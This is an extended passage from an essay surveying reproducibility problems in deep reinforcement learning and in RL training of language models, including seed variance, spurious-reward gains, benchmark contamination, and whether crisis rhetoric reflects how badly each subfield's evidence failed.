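Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how often the field's usual comparisons could be trusted. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari video games, where an algorithm learns each game from two to three hours of play. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. The team repeatedly drew small samples from their 100 runs to see what researchers with less computing power might have reported.

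The median score across games, which most papers used, varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. An algorithm called DER was probably better than a rival with a higher published score. Another algorithm, CURL, had seemed to beat DER because its developers scored it by its maximum scores instead of its performance at the end of training. When both were scored the same way, DER did better.

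On a different set of games, the team estimated the probability that each supposedly improved algorithm would beat its predecessor on a randomly chosen game. For a number of them, it was only 50% to 70%, where 50% means no advantage. The measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a method with large gains on half the games could also score low. Even so, many of the field's small advances were probably much less certain than the papers had implied.

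### What people said at the time

The RL researchers who used the word "crisis" mostly did so in passing. Mania and colleagues wrote in their introduction that increasingly complex methods had led to a "reproducibility crisis", and *How Many Random Seeds?* credited Henderson's team with investigating its causes. Both papers then proposed technical remedies. Henderson's team wrote of "challenges" and called for reform through more runs, significance tests and full reporting of settings.

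Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, gave the bluntest assessment in a February 2018 blog post titled "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet". He described training an agent to swing up a pendulum, one of the field's easiest tasks, with ten random seeds. Three of the runs failed, and he remarked that a 30% failure rate counted as working. He also thought RL needed far too much data and that agents often learned the wrong thing, but he was optimistic about the long term.

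Other complaints from those months were about AI or machine learning in general. In the same month, a news report in *Science*, *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis*, described the whole field as "grappling with a replication crisis". It attributed the crisis to unpublished code and to results that depended on training conditions. Missing code was a problem throughout AI, but sensitivity to random seeds was especially bad in RL, so a reader of the report could easily have overestimated the problem in, for example, image recognition.

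Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, made a different kind of complaint. In December 2017, while accepting an award for a paper he had written with Recht ten years earlier, he told machine learning's largest conference that the field had become "alchemy". He meant that people were building systems that worked without understanding why. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers often build things before anyone can explain them, and that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. In a later *Science* report, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson (2018) distinguished Rahimi's complaint from the reproducibility problem. A result can replicate perfectly while nobody understands it. The PPO case involved some of both problems, because researchers had a working algorithm and the wrong explanation for it.

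*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticised habits such as passing off speculation as explanation and failing to identify what had caused an improvement. People often group it with claims of a crisis, but it was positive about reproducibility, saying that standards had advanced "far beyond what sufficed a decade ago". Its authors stressed that they were insiders who had fallen into the same habits.

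The clearest declaration by an insider came two years later and again covered all of AI. Gundersen, a Norwegian computer scientist, asked readers of a magazine published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to repeat after him that the reproducibility crisis "is real, also for AI". He wrote that the first step towards recovery was accepting that there was a problem.

### The repairs

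Joelle Pineau, one of the main reformers, came from RL and had helped write the Henderson paper. Her own students had struggled to match another lab's results until they tried tricks that weren't in that lab's paper. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the programme that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019. NeurIPS asked authors to submit their code, invited other researchers to try to reproduce papers, and added a reproducibility checklist to the submission process. Three other leading AI conferences had adopted checklists by 2023.

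Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single score. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, and they released free software to calculate both. Researchers adopted these methods, and five years later a paper that criticised the ranges called them one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty.

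Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on code sharing in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that provided code and used public data rose from 11% to 64%. From this they estimated that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%.

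The estimate is much less solid than the count. The team didn't rerun any experiments. It assumed, based on an earlier study, that other researchers can reproduce 86% of papers with code and public data and 33% of papers with public data alone. For 2024 the sum is

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, and the 33% from five in fifteen. Gundersen co-wrote the paper, so at least one person who declared the crisis now sees substantial improvement.

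The checklists may not have caused the improvement in documentation. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast seven kinds of documentation were improving before and after each conference adopted its checklist or guideline. Improvement sped up in only 15 of 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than chance would produce. Papers were already getting better before 2019, probably because researchers increasingly expected one another to share code.

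Not everyone accepts that things have improved. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) says most practitioners know that results are hard to reproduce, "and increasingly so". This claim appeals to common experience, and the count of 56,800 papers is better evidence about code. But the count doesn't separate RL from the rest of AI, and sharing code solves only part of RL's problem, since others can use it to reproduce a lucky run whose result would never replicate.

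### Has the problem gone away?

Studies of RL itself are less encouraging. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, wrote that "substandard practices" had continued despite numerous calls for improvement. Of the 144 experimental RL papers they examined from NeurIPS 2022, 131 compared methods on benchmarks, but only 51 included an experiment designed to show how an algorithm worked.

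They also tested the ranges that reformers had recommended. They ran eight simple algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks, which gave them almost exact true averages, and then checked how often a range calculated from a few runs missed those averages. A 95% range should miss 5% of the time. Reaching that rate took between 10 and 100 runs, depending on how the team weighted the tasks, and the ranges that were reliable with few runs were too wide to show which algorithm was best. The number of runs needed varies between benchmarks, since Agarwal and colleagues had found ten to be enough when they could pool results from 26 Atari games. Neither team would trust ranges calculated from three runs.

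*CRAX* (2026), which introduces a set of RL tasks, shows why three runs can be too few. On two of its tasks, the range was narrower after three runs than after 20, because the first three happened to agree and the next 17 didn't. Three runs per method were not enough to tell which method was best. The paper's main results use ten, an improvement on common practice in 2017.

Differences between codebases also still affect results. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared several implementations of PPO and found that even the good ones performed significantly differently on nine games. It also repeated an earlier study and found that swapping one implementation for another reversed the outcome.

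*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of seed variance. They ran PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, and later tested two newer algorithms on 48 of them. For each task they measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a percentage of the possible range of scores. In their experiments with ordinary supervised learning, the gap never exceeded 5%. On the 21 tasks where all four RL algorithms learned something useful, the average gaps were as follows.

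| Algorithm | Average gap between good and bad runs |
|---|---|
| PPO | 29% |
| SAC | 20% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% |
| TD-MPC | 12% |

On a task that only requires a figure to stand up, scores from identical PPO runs ranged from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000. On a pendulum task, 30% of PPO runs failed, the same failure rate Irpan had joked about eight years earlier for a different algorithm.

Tanaka and Mahmood argue that the popular confidence intervals can hide the gap between good and bad runs. A confidence interval describes how well researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add runs even though the gap does not. A company that trains one robot controller needs to know about that gap, but a paper that follows the reformers' advice may still not show how likely the controller is to fail.

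### Did the repairs work, or did people look away?

The repairs explain part of the calm. Far more papers now come with code, textbooks teach students not to rely on a single random seed, and the standard tools report uncertainty. These changes gave researchers good reason to worry less about missing code and careless reporting. But the alarm was also about variance and about comparisons that depended on details of the code, and those problems remain.

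RL's success in language models probably wasn't what first quieted the field's critics. The loudest complaints came in 2017 and 2018, and by 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Agarwal and colleagues were describing a reproducibility crisis as something unreliable results "could lead to". A few papers are weak evidence about the mood of a field, though. The success of language models surely improved RL's reputation, because it is hard to argue that a technique doesn't work when so many people use products trained with it, and it may well have kept critics quieter since.

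Two other reasons seem at least as important. First, RL's most famous results never depended on small differences between averages. Beating the world's best Go players demonstrates a program's ability, even if nine other training runs failed. The 2017 papers undermined claims that one algorithm was better than another, and researchers could doubt many of those claims without doubting the field. Second, researchers had learned to expect noise, and on Peng's account of psychology, people who expect unreliable results are seldom alarmed by them.

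The other reason is cost. Five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics chip, so for most teams 100 runs was out of the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ between two methods, a researcher needs roughly

n ≈ 16(σ / Δ)²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the difference quadruples the bill. Jordan and colleagues concluded that the field was unlikely to solve this problem and should stop relying on benchmarks alone. The same arithmetic applies to RL on language models, where *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that confirming a gain of two percentage points would take about 99 runs per method, and adds that "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds".

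## Post-training: disputed gains without a declared crisis

Researchers who apply RL to language models inherited the field's noisy comparisons, and in 2025 they ran into new problems. Within a few months, several teams reported that random rewards could raise a model's maths scores, that a popular model had memorised parts of the tests, and that many published gains could be due to chance or poor baselines. Another team argued that the training teaches models nothing fundamentally new. The critics asked for better experiments, and one team won a prize for its negative findings, but none of them appears to have declared a crisis.

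### How training with checkable rewards works

When the rewards come from an automatic check of the answers, researchers call the training RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. GRPO, a widely used version, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward r with the rewards of the whole group: A = (r − average) / standard deviation.
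4. It adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also uses PPO's clip function to limit how much each update changes the model.

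Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so it has to produce a right answer by chance before it can learn from one. If one in a thousand attempts succeeds, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer.

### Scores that rose on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how good the reward needs to be by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that had become the usual choice for such research, with several increasingly bad rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

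| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss is a random control, and the model's score rose even though the reward carried no information about which answers were right. A researcher who tested a new reward on this model and saw a 20-point gain could not conclude that the new reward was any good.

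On Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, random and wrong rewards usually had little effect or lowered scores. Even with Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 edition of the American school contest AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed scores on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The benefit from random rewards is puzzling, because a coin toss rewards and penalises every kind of answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attributed it to clipping. If earlier updates have raised a word's probability past the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so random rewards push the probability back down on average. If it has fallen past the lower limit, they push it back up. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word that starts with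 a probability of 0.85, with limits 20% either way. The upper limit is then 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push can occur. Training on random rewards therefore makes the model do more of what it already tended to do.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a problem that involved no language model. They tested algorithms on a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO shifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

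Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a useful tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. These answers were right much more often than the rest. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. Making the untrained model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. When the team switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a dependable gain. But code can't be the whole explanation, because rewards for wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score when the team gave no reward to answers that used Python.

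### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had memorized the answers, because Qwen2.5 was trained on an enormous amount of web text that could easily have included MATH-500 and its solutions. To test this, they showed models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released later, Qwen completed none word for word.

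This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't prove that contamination caused the gains. The team therefore generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding the opposite of the correct signal quickly ruined the model's performance. The team concluded that Qwen's general skill at maths couldn't explain the earlier gains, since that skill should have helped here too.

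The last step is less secure than the rest, because the arithmetic problems are not only newer than MATH-500 but also different in other ways. On the longer problems, the team estimated a typical word's probability at about 0.5. At that probability, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards produce almost no drift in either direction. Random rewards might therefore fail on any task where the model has no confident habit to strengthen, whether or not its habit on MATH-500 came from memorization.

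Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internals of Qwen models and supports the memorisation explanation, while Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, compares three explanations (a coding habit, memorised answers and the model's general strength) and calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It also notes agreement that almost any reward can look useful on a test older than the model.

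### Small tests and weak baselines

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of published gains. They first tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points and was largest on the smallest tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer adds more than three points. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to eight points. All this variation occurred without retraining the models, so it adds to the differences between training runs that worry other RL researchers.

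The team then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. Some of the results are below.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, before RL | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| After RL: Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| After RL: DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
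| After RL: Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |

The starting model in the first row had already learned to reason by copying solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% from further RL, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Of the RL methods they tested on this small model, only DeepScaleR gave robust gains across the tests.

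RL did much better when it started from a model that had not yet learned to reason in this way. Oat-Zero's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is far too large to be noise. But its gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, which the team took as a sign of overfitting. Contamination could also have contributed, since Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025.

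Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection to seven popular RL papers, some of which had attracted hundreds of thousands of views on X. They argued that most of the papers reported too low a score for the starting model, because the researchers had used an unsuitable prompt or settings, or had failed to recognise correctly worded answers. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, whereas *A Sober Look* had measured 64.3%. With the higher figure as the baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 6.5.

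That subtraction may be unfair. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, pointed out that better testing might also have added 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. The critics agreed that someone should retest all the models the same way, but as far as they knew, the papers' teams had not released the trained ones.

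Evidence from Shao's team suggests that the critics were at least partly right. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards had. The team's original paper had already described a similar test with lorem ipsum text. If a meaningless prompt can raise scores that much, much of the gain from training may come from getting the model to answer in a suitable way, which needs no training.

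### Does the training add abilities?

Training with correct rewards clearly raises scores, even on new problems. But a model could score higher because it has learned to solve more kinds of problem, or because it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes.

Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

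pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model (the model before RL) can solve 80% of problems, each with probability 0.1 per attempt. After training, it can solve only 60% of them, but with probability 0.9.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 5 | 33% | 60% |
| 14 | 62% | 60% |
| 64 | 80% | 60% |

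The trained model is far more reliable, so it is the better choice for anyone who asks each question once. The base model can solve more of the problems, which is useful to someone who can generate 64 answers to each and has a program to pick out a correct one. Both "RL made the model much better" and "RL made the model able to solve fewer problems" are true in this example.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with trained versions on maths, programming and visual problems, using Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.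 In a separate experiment, the share of training problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

A base model given hundreds of attempts could be guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On a test of school maths, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had got right. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six clear cases. These samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the result. The same pattern appeared on programming tests, which are harder to pass by luck.

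The team concluded that current RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and often narrows their range. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen its range.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA got the opposite result in *ProRL* and argued that researchers had stopped training too early. They trained for much longer and reported that the model discovered strategies its base model couldn't find even with extensive sampling. They also used more varied tasks than usual and periodically reset the reference model, an older copy that training normally keeps the model close to. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that ProRL's progress slowed after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

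### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the best attempt to reconcile these results. They applied RL to a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters, and tracked pass@1024 during early training. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while the score for a single attempt kept climbing. They concluded that training first expands what the model can solve and then mostly makes it more reliable. This fits ProRL's early gains but not the steady fall in pass@256 in Yue's experiment, so model size or training details probably matter.

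Evidence from smaller models still mostly supports Yue. *What Broke & Why* reports a test in which a base model and its RL-trained version each had 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The base model solved 20 and the trained model 19, and the trained model solved none of the ten that the base model failed. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, which is one of the few in the dispute known to have had a practical consequence. *What Broke & Why* cautions that 30 problems is a small sample and that the team had not tried the ProRL method.

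Totals like these can hide changes in which problems a model solves. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO no longer solved 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but solved 5.4% that the base model had not. Some of this may be chance, because a model that solves a problem three times in a thousand has about a 54% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Such a problem could count as lost or newly solved even if training had changed nothing.

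*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the losses. Training strengthens the model's most common answer when that answer is right, but when the right answer is rare, training may strengthen a common wrong one until the model stops producing the right one. The paper recommends treating three aims separately: keeping rare correct solutions, making common ones more reliable, and finding new ones.

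Researchers also disagree about what would count as a new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through training and found that its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. That is a slightly wider range by Yue's measure, but they took it as proof that the model had the knowledge all along, partly because its internal representation of reasoning mistakes hardly changed. Tang and colleagues likewise describe the "discovery" phase as unlocking dormant abilities. If a newly solved problem can always count as evidence of a dormant ability, pass@k can't settle the disagreement.

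By late 2026, the evidence suggested that ordinary RL mainly makes small and medium-sized models more reliable and can narrow their range. It also suggested that longer training or larger models can widen that range for a time, but nobody had shown how far.

### What the researchers did about it

On the four-step scale, most of the critics called for reform. Hochlehnert and colleagues asked researchers to test models at least ten times on small benchmarks and to publish their code, prompts and outputs. Chandak and colleagues also wanted trained models and individual answers released. In their post, they came closest of these critics to declaring a crisis, suggesting that the papers' claims could be noise and asking, "are we really moving forward?" But they also said that the methods might have promise. One commenter first read the post as a takedown but came to think it meant only that the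 papers had not given enough evidence for their conclusions.

Shao and colleagues asked for tests on a wider range of models. In the first version of their abstract, in June 2025, they left the mechanism to future work. They were blunter in the February 2026 revision, where they blamed clipping and warned that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Yue and colleagues went a little further than the others by asking for new kinds of RL, including training in which a model interacts with its environment over many turns. That is close to a change of programme, but they still regarded RL as the way forward.

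Most of these critics were insiders. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who had helped to develop RLVR, co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*. In his May 2025 Interconnects article, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, he wrote that a number of papers had made it unclear what RLVR was doing for open models in maths, but he also explained why he was optimistic about the next phase. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly called for stricter measurement while judging the method "valuable and industry-ready".

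Two leading conferences recognized the critics' work. NeurIPS made Yue's paper a runner-up for its best paper award, and in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Awards* (2025) the selection committee called it a "critically important negative finding" about an assumption behind much research. Luke Zettlemoyer, a committee member, co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, which ICML accepted in 2026.

Other researchers turned the setbacks into research topics. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied contamination, linked the conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. *Tricks or Traps?* reviewed common RL techniques because contradictory advice about them was confusing practitioners. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to find out how much a model can already do.

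It's hard to call the field complacent, because researchers published the bad results, rewarded some of them and investigated their causes. But they didn't treat those results as a judgment on post-training as a whole.

### Two reasons for the calm

One reason is that the models were clearly getting better. Yue opened his award talk with AI's medals in the International Mathematical Olympiad and a world programming contest, and he called RLVR the key to the success of reasoning models before explaining its limits. Raschka wrote in his 2025 overview, *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, that reasoning training "reliably improves model accuracy". *Ring-Zero* provides more direct evidence, because its first stage applied RL to a base model without human-written solutions. The model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after that stage and 92.5% after further training, which included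 learning from its own shortened solutions.

These successes are good evidence that RL works, but they do little to answer the more specific criticisms. A medal can't show whether a model learned something new or just became more reliable, or whether one research group's algorithm is better than another's. The leading companies also reveal little about their training, so outsiders can't tell how much of their models' improvement comes from RL. But even on Yue's account, the training made a right answer more likely on the first try, which is what most users want.

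The other reason is that most of the critiques concerned particular models and tests. Random rewards worked mainly on Qwen, the contamination was worst on MATH-500 and other older tests, and the most disappointing results in *A Sober Look* came from further training of small models that could already reason. A researcher could respond by trying another model, using newer questions or repeating the test more times, without doubting the basic method. Correct rewards also improved scores on AIME 2025 and the newly generated arithmetic, where random rewards did not.

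This defence is weaker than it sounds because so many researchers relied on the same model. Shao and colleagues called Qwen the de facto choice for open research on RLVR. When they tried two recently published methods on other models, the gains often disappeared. A problem with one model could therefore affect much of the published literature, even if it mattered little to companies that train their own models.

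The defence does not cover Yue's result either, which held across several models, three kinds of task and, in a smaller comparison, six algorithms. The result challenged a general belief that RL teaches language models new ways to reason, as it had taught other programs new strategies in Go. But researchers who gave up that belief still had a method that made models more reliable, and the paper suggested what to try next.

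## Does crisis talk follow the size of the evidential failure?

Perhaps post-training researchers stayed calm because their evidence was in better shape. On this view, an outsider can use talk of a crisis as a rough guide to how badly a field's evidence has failed:

1. Researchers declare a crisis when the evidence for their field's main claims fails badly.
2. Researchers in interpretability and evaluation declared a crisis more than researchers in post-training did.
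3. So the evidence failed worse in interpretability and evaluation.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise as it stands. The outsider can infer a failure from a declared crisis only if researchers never declare one unless their evidence has failed badly. To infer that a quiet field is healthy, she also has to assume that researchers declare a crisis every time their evidence fails badly. Neither assumption is safe if, as Lakens argues, how serious a problem feels can vary independently of how real it is.

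### Who declared more?

The second premise is right about evaluation, where Karpathy explicitly declared a crisis and some specialists adopted his phrase. It is more doubtful about interpretability. Google DeepMind's team publicly dropped a method and then a goal, which is a stronger response than the calls for reform in post-training, but the team did not declare a crisis. The argument also leaves out RL, where talk of a "reproducibility crisis" faded after 2018 although some of the main problems remained.

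These comparisons rest on cited examples, because nobody seems to have published a count of crisis language by AI subfield. Such a count is feasible, since *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* reports that articles about a "reproducibility crisis" or "replication crisis" have increased in PubMed, a database of medical research.

The closest measure of crisis talk in AI is a count of critical papers. In *Did AI get more negative recently?*, Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2022) scored 1,550 papers by hand, from −1 for papers that call earlier work basically flawed to +1 for those that build on it. They then trained a language model to score over 41,000 NLP and machine learning papers published up to 2021. It classed 3.9% of the NLP papers and 2.3% of the machine learning papers as negative. In NLP, the share had risen from 2% in 2015 to 4%.

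The count measures criticism rather than alarm. It can include a paper that calmly shows a popular test is broken, but it leaves out posts like Karpathy's. The model also misclassified some very critical papers as positive, so the true shares may be higher. The count can't separate interpretability from RL because machine learning is a single category here.

In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the statements in 16,067 "Limitations" sections from two leading NLP conferences. They compared 29 research areas on 40 kinds of limitation, using the 6,742 papers whose area they knew. Only 32 of the 1,160 combinations of area and limitation differed significantly from the average. In one of these, interpretability papers mentioned gaps in theory 2.77 times as often as expected.

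Interpretability researchers may therefore be somewhat more willing to admit that they lack theory, but authors in most areas admit to much the same things. The test was strict, so it could have missed small differences. Thaeprasit and colleagues also stress that their data capture "what is said rather than what is true".

Researchers are much more likely to report weaknesses in their work when they are asked to. Fewer than 10% of papers had a Limitations section before the conferences required one, compared with 97.8% at the first conference with the rule. Such a large increase within a year almost certainly reflects the rule rather than weaker research.

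### The same kinds of failure side by side

If the argument's conclusion were true, interpretability and evaluation should have had clearly worse setbacks than post-training. The table puts similar failures next to each other. A dash means that a kind of failure played no large part in a subfield's public disputes, though examples may exist.

| Kind of failure | Interpretability | Evaluation | Reinforcement learning | Post-training |
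|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to a simple baseline | Prompting steered models better than SAE features | – | A table of numbers beat deep RL on the hardest walking task | A meaningless prompt raised scores nearly as much as random rewards |
| Success on a random control | SAE features looked readable even in random networks | – | – | Coin-toss rewards raised a maths score by 21 points |
| Contamination or leakage | – | Models had seen software used in SWE-bench Verified | – | Qwen could complete over half of the MATH-500 problems word for word |
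| Failed reproduction | A control that worked on a one-layer model in 2023 gave no clear result on larger ones | One model scored 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the set-up | Three versions of one algorithm averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 | Some published gains were not significant on retesting |
| Doubtful measure | Readability scores did not show what a model had learned | Accuracy on a bias test partly reflected reasoning | A humanoid could earn nearly 5,000 points by standing still | Counting newly solved problems could not settle whether an ability was new |

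Post-training is the only subfield with an entry in every row, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. But the number of entries is a poor measure of damage, because some may be much more serious than others.

Contamination provides a cleaner comparison, because MATH-500 is both a benchmark and a tool of post-training research, so its leak affected both subfields. People in evaluation count leaks like this among the reasons for their crisis, whereas post-training researchers could switch to newer questions. The size of the leak can't explain this difference, because both subfields faced the same one.

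But it may have done more damage in evaluation, because evaluation researchers are supposed to provide trustworthy tests, while post-training researchers need only one clean test to show that their method works. A fair comparison therefore depends on what survived each setback and what had relied on the failed result. Nobody has counted the papers behind each claim, so the last column below is a judgement.

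| Setback | What survived | What had depended on the result |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs lost to simple methods | Linear probes, causal methods and some exploratory uses of SAEs | Interpretability's most popular project of 2024 |
| SAE features looked readable in random networks | Signs that trained networks contain more abstract features | Claims that a high readability score reveals what a model has learned |
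| Benchmarks measured something other than what they were named for | The general finding that models have improved | Claims in all four subfields about qualities such as reasoning or bias |
| RL scores changed with the random seed and the code | Landmark results, such as beating the best Go players | Many published claims that one algorithm is better than another |
| Random rewards worked on Qwen | Gains from correct rewards on new problems | Papers that tested a new reward only on Qwen |
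| Base models overtook trained ones after many attempts | Better performance on the first attempt | The belief that RL teaches language models new ways to reason |

The argument fits evaluation, which probably had the worst failure because researchers in the other three subfields use its tests. But the evidence did not clearly fail worse in interpretability than in post-training. SAEs were the centre of attention in interpretability, although many of its results never relied on them. The belief that RL teaches new ways to reason was at least as important to post-training as SAEs were to interpretability, and much of the open research in post-training depended on one family of models.

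Post-training's most basic claim, that the training makes models better, has held up, whereas nobody has fully reverse-engineered a large language model. A defender of the argument could point to this difference, but interpretability researchers had hoped for full reverse-engineering rather than claimed it, so not achieving it isn't a failure of published evidence.

### Why nobody can rank the failure rates

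The subfields can't be ranked by failure rate because the available rates measure different things. In evaluation, 46.6% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of validity. In RL, 30% of the PPO runs in Tanaka and Mahmood's study failed on a pendulum task. In post-training, Qwen completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems. Interpretability has no such figure for the field as a whole.

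Critics also tend to test popular methods or results that already look suspicious, so their targets aren't a random sample. The Stanford team found faults in 84% of the benchmark questions it flagged, but it was looking for faulty questions, so the share among all questions must be lower.

The number of known failures also depends on how hard people look. Suppose two fields each contain 100 false claims, but critics look harder at the first and find 80 there, compared with 10 in the second. The first field will appear eight times as bad. SAEs could have come to look worse in this way after Google DeepMind released a free set that anyone could test.

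Even perfectly accurate error rates would not show how important the wrong claims are. A field in which 40% of minor comparisons are wrong may be healthier than one in which 5% of claims are wrong but everyone builds on them.

### A control case: recommender systems

The argument's first premise needs testing in a field with a serious, measured failure, and recommender systems are a good candidate. These programs predict which films, products or songs a person will want. Researchers usually evaluate them by hiding some of each user's past choices and checking whether the program ranks the hidden items near the top of its list.

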